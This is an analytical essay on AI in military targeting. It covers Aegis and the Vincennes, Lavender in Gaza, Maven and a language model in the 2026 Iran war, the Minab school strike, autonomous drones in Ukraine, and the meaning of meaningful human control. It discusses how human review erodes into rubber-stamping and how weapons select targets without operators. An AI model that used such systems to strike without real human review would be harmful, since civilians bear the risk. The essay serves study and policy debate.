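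Aegis had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and transmitting the code of an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Navy's inquiry concluded that, under the stress of combat, they had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The equipment also made the climb hard to notice, because it showed altitude as a number on a small screen and a sailor had to compare successive readings. The fighter's code probably came from another aircraft back at the airfield. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

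The case supports better displays more strongly than it supports letting the computer decide. Aegis measured altitude correctly, but altitude is only a clue to intent. An automated system that relied on range, course, take-off from a shared military airfield and failure to answer radio warnings might also have fired.

### A design that varies the human check

Checking every alert takes time that an army may not have in a large war. Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College expect thousands of targets a day in such a war, and they propose a method for sending analysts only where they are most needed. Its two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 100, are the machine's confidence in its identification and the commander's tolerance for risk. The commander sets this tolerance low in a city full of civilians, and higher in open country or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.

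Nine rules combine the two inputs, confidence and tolerance, to select one of three settings. If both are low, people verify the output of every stage. If both are high, software finds the target, selects the unit to attack it and checks for danger to civilians and friendly forces without anyone confirming the steps in between. In the middle setting, a person steps in only when the identification or the risk estimate fails a strict test. In all three settings, an officer then reviews the case and decides whether to fire.

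The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories, so that a tiny change in a score doesn't suddenly change how it treats a target. A confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high, and a tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four of the nine rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they call for moderate, minimum, maximum and moderate human involvement, the controller scores these as 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5. The average is 0.5, which means moderate oversight because it falls between 0.25 and 0.75.

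The proposal allocates analysts' time sensibly, but it relies heavily on the confidence score. A classifier can give a high score to an unfamiliar object it has misidentified, and those errors would get the fewest checks. The score also measures only how well an object matches a class. A classifier could assign 99 percent confidence to a truck in Barisha without establishing that the truck is a military target. The knob puts speed and risk on one scale, although the commander's own soldiers gain from the speed while people living near the target may bear the added risk. Lowrance and colleagues leave experiments for future work, so nobody yet knows how often the design would catch an error.

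Much of the responsibility also falls on the last step. On the minimum setting, the officer who authorises the attack is the first person to look at the target. To avoid a queue at this step, the proposal would let several officers approve attacks and pass cases from busy teams to quieter ones.

### Lavender in Gaza

How useful that last check is depends on how long it takes. The best-known allegations concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. They said that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a name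 before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the army had a tool that helped process information about suspects, but they disagree about whether it in effect produced the list and whether analysts really checked the targets.

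If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, and one person could have gone through the whole list in 206 hours, or five working weeks. Lavender also differs from software that looks for launchers, because labelling someone a "militant" already amounts to a judgement that the army may attack them. The investigation listed clues such as frequent changes of phone or address, which are also common among civilians fleeing a war.

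### Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

American use of AI in targeting is better documented because officials have described it on the record. Project Maven began in 2017 with software for sorting drone footage. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that now does far more than search video.

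The US military's Maven system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose description is reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. By March 2026, the US military was using Maven in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that a Pentagon memorandum that month ordered Maven to be made a permanent, separately funded programme by the end of the fiscal year.

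The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was its largest test. O'Connor puts the targets struck in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. The White House counted over 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed in March that those forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds.

None of this shows how many of the 13,000 targets the software found. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases usually come from lists people have compiled over many years. For those sites, Maven may have mainly been used to rank them and match them with weapons quickly. The White House also said that all the targets were legitimate military ones, while The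 New York Times and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Death tolls range from 156 (O'Connor) to 182 (Iranian state media), and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images show separate entrances added between mid-2015 and early 2016 and a play area from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

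The accounts of what went wrong agree that the American information was years out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

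Cohen, citing anonymous sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports a more serious allegation, that the databases did contain warnings of severely outdated intelligence and that senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued in March that the use of old intelligence already showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In July, Senator Tim Kaine sent the Pentagon a letter, based on press reports, asking why the school had stayed on the list (Kaine, 2026). By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

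The role of AI is disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but also cites a preliminary military assessment that the school was on a target list generated by AI without adequate human supervision. These accounts can be reconciled. If the site had been in the database since before 2019, people put it there. Software could still have added the old entry to the target list for the first day. In that case, people made the original mistake and the software quickly passed it on.

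Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images would have revealed the school. But software makes such checks only if someone has set it up to do so, and the missile hit the school on 28 February even though Maven was available.

### What language models do in targeting

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest part of these systems. According to Klare, Anthropic's model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Users could ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI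 and others to replace it.

Sources differ on how much the model contributed. The Decoder says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that it "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The figure of 1,000 is suspiciously close to the total number of targets struck that day, so it may be the output of the whole system rather than of the model alone. But a point of interest differs little from a proposed target if an officer simply approves whatever is at the top of the list. None of these accounts says how often the model was wrong.

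The next step is agents, which are language models that plan a task, use other software to carry it out, check the result and try again. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, the Pentagon foresees using them in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A commander could say in ordinary language that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and the agent would search every available source for clues. Older software could look only for things its programmers had anticipated. An agent could also send a drone for a closer look when the evidence was poor, or notice that a patrol's report of "a small convoy" didn't fit an intercepted request for fuel.

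Davidovic argues that these same abilities make human judgment ineffective in the parts of the process where agents work. The agent decides what to look for, which reports to rely on and when it has enough evidence. By the time a person sees the recommendation, most of the interpretation is done. She therefore thinks armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data and manage battles where lives are at stake, though she considers a ban unrealistic.

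Commanders have always depended on staff to filter what reaches them, and Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do most of the work of targeting. But a commander can question an analyst who has worked on one site for a week, and would find it difficult to question an agent that has combined hundreds of sources in a minute. The reviewer can still catch a seven-year-old photograph if the agent is designed to display the age and origin of each piece of evidence and the reviewer has time to open it. Davidovic's argument is about what such agents would do, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with them.

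### More targets than people can check

Software can analyse video faster than people can, does not tire after six hours of footage, and can search areas for which no army has enough analysts. These gains do not necessarily make attacks more accurate. Shabibi examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The evidence is only suggestive, because the military keeps secret which strikes used the software, and a rise in deaths could also result from more strikes or looser rules. Still, it does not support the claim that better detection alone protects civilians.

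Faster analysis also does not update old data. It can make the problem worse, because a polished map with a ranked list looks equally current whether an entry dates from yesterday or from 2013. Decoys can fool software as well as people. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers and, according to Ukrainian officials, tricked Russian forces into firing expensive cruise missiles at them. An enemy who discovers which shape fools a classifier can use it wherever the same software is running.

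The number of proposals also makes careful review difficult. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. Tired or hurried reviewers may accept what the machine proposes, a tendency known as automation bias. But spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which about 21 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. That is a small staff for a campaign of this size, though they would need training. Recruiting them could also be difficult. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that even in 2017 he could hardly find people for such jobs.

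Machines could do some of this checking. Targeting experts in the same investigation suggested automatically comparing each entry with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. The threshold for a warning could be low, because a false alarm would take only a few minutes of an analyst's time. Someone would also have to make sure that hurried commanders couldn't ignore the warnings. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them.

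## Can a weapon be left to choose and attack its own targets?

With targeting software such as Maven, an officer still has to approve the strike. An autonomous weapon attacks without that approval. Navies have used such weapons against missiles since about 1980, and drones that hunt radars have been in service for decades. Sending a weapon to look for trucks near a town, or for people anywhere, is newer and riskier. The risk depends heavily on how many harmless things in the area resemble the target.

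| Kind of attack | What a person settles beforehand | How established it is |
|---|---|---|
| Homing on a target that a person picked | The individual target | Routine |
| Defence against incoming missiles | What to protect, and which speeds and directions count as a threat | Routine |
| Hunting radars, submarines or warships by profile | The type of target, the area and the time | Established |
| Hunting vehicles or other objects on land by profile | The type of target, the area and the time | New, with tests and some use in Ukraine |
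| Hunting people | Little more than the area and the time | New, with one reported test in Ukraine |

### Homing on a target a person picked

Many of the "AI drones" in news reports are not autonomous weapons, because they only home in on a target that a pilot has chosen. Once the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, software stores its appearance, looks for the same pattern in each new frame, and steers the drone to keep the vehicle in the centre of the picture. Pilots want this help because the radio link often fails just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or comes within range of a jammer.

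According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found in March 2025 that self-guidance over the last 100 to 1,000 metres raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs nearly seven drones for each hit without self-guidance and fewer than one and a half with it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 percent. The military news site Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing ones.

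A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade who has used the software told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and followed vehicles poorly over rough ground. The hit rate also measures only whether the drone reached the object the pilot marked. If the pilot mistook a farmer's van for an army one, better guidance makes the mistake more likely to kill someone.

Still, the pilot judges the target only seconds before impact, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres in 4 to 36 seconds. Somebody may step into the blast area in that time, but artillery crews take the same risk with every shell they fire.

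A software change can turn a drone that homes in on a target chosen by its pilot into one that selects its own. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some Ukrainian weapons can continue to the target after jamming cuts the link, and that they may hold a library of targets they are allowed to hit. If a drone uses the library only to keep track of a truck the pilot marked, the pilot chose the target. But if it loses the truck in smoke and accepts the next object that matches, it has selected a target itself. The airframe, camera and warhead are the same in both cases, so an inspector could not tell from the outside which kind of weapon it was.

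### How much time missile defence leaves

Defence against missiles is the clearest case for letting a weapon fire by itself, because there is so little time to respond. A ship's radar might detect a missile skimming the sea 20 kilometres away, and the crew might need to destroy it at least 2 kilometres out to avoid the debris. That leaves 18 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 60 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 metres a second covers it in 18 seconds.

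The crew gets only part of that time. If the software takes 5 seconds to confirm that the radar echoes belong to a real object, and the interceptor takes another 5 to fly out, the crew has 50 seconds left in the slower case and 8 in the faster one.

In 50 seconds, a trained officer can read the object's speed, height and course, check whether an airliner is due, make one radio call and wait briefly for an answer, and ask the captain. There may also be time for a second shot if the first misses, though every second of deliberation makes that less likely. In 8 seconds, an officer who is already watching the screen can notice the alert and press a button. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that short decision windows turn supervision into rubber-stamping. That is clearly right in the 8-second case, where requiring approval would delay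 the shot without giving the officer time to assess the target.

The faster missile is also easier to identify. An airliner flies at about 250 metres a second, so an object approaching at 300 could be an airliner with a tailwind, but nothing carrying civilian passengers travels at 1,000. A friendly fighter or missile might come closer to that speed, so crews need to know where their own side is flying. The profile is therefore most reliable for the fast missile, which leaves a person the least time to decide. When a slower object makes the profile ambiguous, a person has some time to think. More time doesn't guarantee a better decision, as the crew of the Vincennes showed.

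An attack by many weapons at once can leave as little time to decide on each target as an attack by one fast weapon. Six of the slower missiles arriving together leave about 8 seconds for each, the same as a single fast one. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes six minutes to cover the 18 kilometres, but if sixty come at once, one officer has less than six seconds for each. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* argues that in mass drone attacks, having a person approve every interception can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance.

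People do most of the useful thinking before such an attack. They decide when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions it covers and how fast an object must be moving to count as a threat. They also switch it off when friendly aircraft are due. During the attack they can stop the whole system if something looks wrong, but they can't judge each shot.

### Radars, submarines and trucks

Weapons that detect and attack targets on their own have existed for decades. T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, lists several in *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, published by the Atlantic Council in 2023. In 1979 the US Navy fielded Captor, a mine that kept a torpedo anchored to the seabed and released it when its sensors confirmed that a designated target was in range. More than ten countries operate the Israeli Harpy, a drone that flies to an area chosen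 before launch and searches for radars by detecting their signals.

Military radars suit autonomous weapons because their pulses differ from those of most civilian equipment and they normally remain lawful targets for as long as the drone is in the air. Tanks share some of these advantages, since few civilians own anything similar. Trucks don't, because civilians use similar ones, and a civilian truck borrowed by an army is a lawful target only while the army is using it. The ICRC holds that sending an autonomous weapon after a type of troop carrier would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. This depends on what the user could expect when activating the weapon, so the attack would be unlawful even if no civilian vehicle was hit.

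Russia appears to have gone further than weapons that hunt radars. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. Bondar infers this from the drones' hardware and behaviour. Intercepted drones had no parts for communicating with an operator but had enough computing power to recognise objects. The drones flew through jamming, selected targets independently and apparently used painted markings to recognise one another and stay together.

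### Why area and time matter

The danger of hunting by profile depends on how many civilian look-alikes the weapon meets, and a commander can estimate this before launch:

*Expected wrong attacks = (civilian look-alikes present at the start + those that arrive) × false-match rate*

In a hypothetical case, a group of drones spends six hours searching 25 square kilometres around a town for army trucks. Twenty civilian trucks of a similar shape are there at the start, and ten more arrive every hour. If the software mistakes 1 percent of these look-alikes for targets (its false-match rate), the expected number of wrong attacks is (20 + 60) × 0.01 = 0.8. If the commander instead limits the drones to 5 square kilometres and half an hour, they encounter about 4 civilian trucks at the start and 1 that arrives later, and the expected number falls to 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

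The software is the same in both cases, but the risk is sixteen times lower. To achieve the same reduction over the larger area and longer period, engineers would have to cut the false-match rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,600. Shrinking only the area would give 0.16, and shortening only the time would give 0.25, so a commander has good reason to do both.

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 55 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second. Often they aren't independent. A classifier that confuses one popular model of delivery truck with an army vehicle will make the same error with every truck of that model. The number of arrivals can also rise suddenly. If shelling starts an evacuation and 300 similar trucks enter the larger area, the expected number of wrong attacks rises to 3.2, provided the drones have enough warheads left. The user is supposed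 to foresee such changes and can't react to them once the drones are out of contact.

A small number of mistaken strikes doesn't settle the legal question if, as the ICRC holds, every possible strike must be lawful. Read literally, that test would rule out every weapon with any error rate, including the ones people aim. A more workable reading is that a commander must keep the number as low as feasible and must not launch a weapon where civilian look-alikes can be expected. This reading allows a torpedo mine that waits for submarines in deep water, even if its software is poor, because there are almost no look-alikes there. It rules out most searches for trucks near towns. If the target profile is a human being, every civilian and every wounded soldier is a look-alike.

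### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, a report emerged that Ukraine had let drones hunt people. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) retell the account. According to this account, a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in what the developers called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked what they found.

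Kokhanovskyy said that the crew had no link to the weapon and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Afterwards, people flew piloted drones over the area to see what had happened and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence for the test and its results. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and he sells drones, so an impressive story may help his business. But he was describing something that Ukraine officially forbids, and three targets for ten drones is a modest claim. At least seven drones are also unaccounted for, unless several hit the same target. They may have crashed, found nothing or struck something that the later flights missed. Nobody can check without video, and Small Wars Journal notes that weapons with no data link leave investigators few logs or recordings to examine.

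If the software attacked everything it recognised, the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians fell entirely on whoever chose the area. That might be defensible where only enemy troops remain. Neither account explains how the unit established that no civilians were there, or whether the drones would have attacked a soldier who was already wounded.

Land mines have killed people without a further human decision for well over a century, so headlines overstated the case when they described the Bakhmut test as the first autonomous killing of humans. It is unclear whether it was the first even for drones. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that weapons able to attack without a data link had been among those used against retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone while operating that way. The Bakhmut test differs in that somebody involved in the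 technology openly described it as deliberate.

It was reportedly a one-off. Ukraine bars its drones from making the final decision to target people, though officials at the same event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Kokhanovskyy has since moved on to a battery of 64 interceptor drones that, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), needs a person only at the last step. That is a better use of the same skills, since interceptors target machines in the air rather than people.

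### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second incident is much stronger. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report from August, Kramer (2026) established how the drone worked by interviewing drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

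According to these sources, people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once close, it was to pick its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

Several findings indicate that no operator was connected. The drones had cameras but no antennas, so they could not send video or receive commands by radio. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six and that none was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could see stored images of the terrain, which the drone compared with its camera view to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of object it was to attack.

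The code is the most important evidence because only its list of target types shows that the drone was meant to search for targets once it arrived. A drone without an antenna could be flying to set coordinates, as many older models do, and terrain images would help it get there.

Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. The reporters photographed the modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures what they were. As Meduza points out, the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Independent sources have therefore confirmed only the hardware in similar drones, and the account of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. Bondar, whom Kramer interviewed, considers the module the best proof so far that Russia is experimenting with autonomous targeting, and says this would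 be the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the injured.

The software may have recognised its target correctly. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, so the immediate cause was bad steering. People had already committed the more serious wrong by choosing to attack a petrol station in a city. None of the reports mentions any military use of the station, and without such use, a pilot steering the drone by hand would also have been attacking a civilian object. The search was short and covered a tiny area, which shows that limits on time and area protect civilians only if few of them are in the area.

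Autonomy removed one chance of saving the victims. Bubynets was running when the drone came down, and a pilot with a video link might have seen her and turned away. The pilot might also have carried on, as Russian pilots have often done, but without a link nobody could make that choice. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim".

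Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing such drones in the city since May, mostly against pumps and tanks at petrol stations and against military recruitment offices. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says his country is also testing weapons in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. No deaths from the Ukrainian tests are known.

### Testing the arguments

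Hammes's title states the military case in its boldest form, but he doesn't defend autonomy in all conditions. He accepts that refusing it was right during the long American campaign of drone strikes against individuals, when analysts had days or weeks to study each target, and says it would still be right in such conditions. His argument is about large wars, in which he thinks it is unethical for a democracy to send its citizens to fight without the weapons to win.

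**Jamming** is Hammes's main reason. Both armies in Ukraine disrupt each other's links, and he calls full autonomy "the logical conclusion" of that contest. War on the Rocks likewise argues that where links and satellite signals fail, armed forces can only make the machine intelligent enough to operate on its own. But Ukraine's experience since 2023 shows there are intermediate steps. When jamming affects only the last kilometre, a person can still pick the target and the drone can home in on it. When it affects the whole route, a drone that navigates by terrain images can still reach a bridge or a depot whose location a person has approved. Armed forces have to choose between letting the machine hunt by profile and not attacking only when the target is moving and no operator can see it. Mobile radars and missile launchers behind the front are such targets, and they are among those for which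 profiles work best.

The need for speed is a decisive reason to let a weapon choose and attack its own targets in missile defence, where a person may have 8 seconds to respond. It is a much weaker reason when the target is a parked truck, because a drone circling above can wait a minute for an operator's answer if it has a communications link.

The argument from numbers is harder to dismiss. Hammes expects thousands of drones in the air at once and sees no way to use so many without autonomy. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who favours regulation, also lists staff shortages among the attractions of autonomous weapons in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. But approving targets takes far fewer people than flying drones. Flying 1,000 drones by hand takes 1,000 pilots. If the drones fly themselves and each proposes one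 target in an hour, 17 people can spend a minute on each target. The shortage of pilots is therefore a good reason to automate flying but a poor reason to automate the choice of target, unless jamming also stops the drones from sending back pictures.

Precision is the argument for autonomous weapons most likely to persuade people who care mainly about civilians. Some experts whom Kramer cites argue that future rules should require weapons to carry AI, because an artillery shell hits whatever is beneath it. A drone that looks for tanks before striking could do less harm than a barrage across the same field. But a gunner knows where the shells will land and roughly when, and can ask somebody to check the place first. Ukraine's high hit rates also come from drones whose pilots had already picked the target, so those rates don't measure how well a drone chooses targets itself.

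The ICRC's central objection to autonomous weapons is that the user cannot know who or what the weapon will strike. This objection doesn't apply to a weapon that homes in on a target the user has chosen. It does apply to a ship's defensive gun, but matters little there because almost anything that fits the gun's target profile is a missile heading for the ship. The problem is manageable when the targets are radars or submarines, but serious when they are trucks. When the targets are people, the objection is close to decisive, because a target profile can't contain the facts that make a person a lawful target. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable, and to restrict all others.

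Supporters of autonomy often reply that an enemy will build such weapons anyway. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, two academics writing in Asia Times, answer that an adversary's conduct does not release a state from its own legal duties. That is legally correct, but it offers little comfort to a unit whose pilots are being hunted by Russian drones. The existing duty to take precautions is a more practical limit. In the ICRC's view, the law may require an attacker to use a different weapon that lets a person step in, if using it is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. At Bakhmut, piloted drones flew over the same ground soon after the attack to count the dead. If their links worked then, the unit has to explain why it could not have used them for the attack.

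## When does a person actually control a weapon?

A person's place in the loop is a poor guide to how much control they have. An officer with eight seconds to approve a shot at an incoming missile is formally in the loop, but has time only to press a button. A crew that anchors a torpedo mine in deep water takes no further part in the attack, yet can predict fairly well what the torpedo will hit. Since 2013, diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have mostly discussed control in terms of *meaningful human control*, the idea that people must have enough knowledge, time and power to govern each use of force, though they still disagree about how much is enough.

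### Where the phrase came from

*Killer Robots* (April 2013), by the British group Article 36, examined a promise that the British government had just made in parliament, that weapons would "always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence paper was hard to reconcile with that promise. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the system applied the law of war properly.

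Somebody always sets some limits on a mission, so almost any weapon could be described as under human control. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks*. The people planning an attack would need to know about the area, the weapon's effects, and why the system had proposed a particular object as a target. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for it.

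That November, Article 36 asked diplomats at what point control stops being meaningful, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). Delegations from 87 countries held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, and "meaningful human control" became a major theme, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*.

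Many people who took up the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" shortened it to "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that the shorter version could mean control over a weapon, over its targeting functions or over each attack. The difference matters in practice because a navy may be able to recall, repair and reprogramme an armed drone boat without anyone knowing which ship it will hit.

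### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know they ought to help a stranger in trouble across the street and still be unable to go out. The behaviour comes from the person's own mind but does not respond to a strong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to people and machines working together and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

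*Tracking* means that the whole system, including its operators and screens, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If the facts were different, its behaviour would change to match. For example, if children were near the target, the system would detect them and the attack would change. Getting the right result once isn't enough. The philosophers give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its photographs, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

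*Tracing* means that what the system does leads back to at least one designer or user who properly understands the system and its moral significance. That person's decision may come long before the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but chose earlier to drink and drive.

Suppose a captain sends a drone to destroy an army truck parked behind a barn, and wants the attack stopped if a civilian comes near. The flight takes four minutes, and a pilot watches the video until impact. The attack tracks the captain's reasons because the pilot would see a farmer walking round the barn and turn the drone away. It would not track them if the video were too poor to tell a farmer from a soldier, or if the pilot had six other drones to watch. If the drone loses its link ten seconds before impact and homes in on the truck by itself, the attack tracks the captain's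 reasons only for the first three minutes and fifty seconds.

Now suppose the drone has no link and searches the farm for anything shaped like a truck. It may destroy the truck the captain had in mind. But it would have destroyed the farmer's truck if that had been there instead, so the attack fails the tracking condition even when it hits the intended target.

Whether the strike meets the tracing condition depends on who understood the drone. A captain who knows that the software confuses farm trucks with army ones, and sends it to a farm anyway, is a person to whom the strike leads back. If the manufacturer changed the software overnight without telling the unit, the captain no longer understands the weapon. The strike may then lead back to the engineer who approved the change, provided the engineer knew how the new version would behave around farms. If nobody knew, tracing fails. (Whether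 anyone then bears the blame is a further question.)

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the condition is too strict. A thermostat keeps an office at the chosen temperature even when a visiting colleague with a medical condition needs it warmer. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason, but its owner still controls it. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, even though they are using it criminally. Wood adds that no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons.

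Wood is right that a weapon doesn't have to reason. But the tracking condition applies to the people and the machine together, and the example of the gun has the same ambiguity that UNIDIR found in the shortened phrase. The shooter controls the gun but not whom the bullets hit, and Article 36 was asking about control over whom they hit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also don't claim that control makes an attack right. A pilot can have plenty of control over a drone and knowingly steer it into a petrol station full of civilians.

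### Four things to check

An army can't inspect a philosophical condition directly, so it needs questions it can answer. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, compares definitions of meaningful human control that four organisations proposed between 2014 and 2017. All four require the user to have good information about the attack, and three also require some means of intervening. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, wants enough time to deliberate, while the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes testing and training. None of the four expressly lists the authority to refuse, although an operator who cannot refuse has very little control.

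| Part of control | What an inspector could ask | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target and the machine | Can the operator explain why the system proposed this object, how old the evidence is and what the software tends to confuse? | The screen shows only a label and a score |
| Time to judge | How long does a proper check take, and how long does the operator get? | A check takes five minutes, but a new target arrives every minute |
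| Authority to refuse | How often do operators refuse, and what happens to them afterwards? | Refusing requires a superior's permission, but approving doesn't |
| Means to stop | How late can a stop command arrive, and does it get through jamming? | The link fails before the drone reaches the area |

Strength in one part of control does not make up for the absence of another. An operator with ten minutes of excellent video still lacks control if their orders don't allow them to refuse. Israeli officers described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which would be too little time however good the database was.

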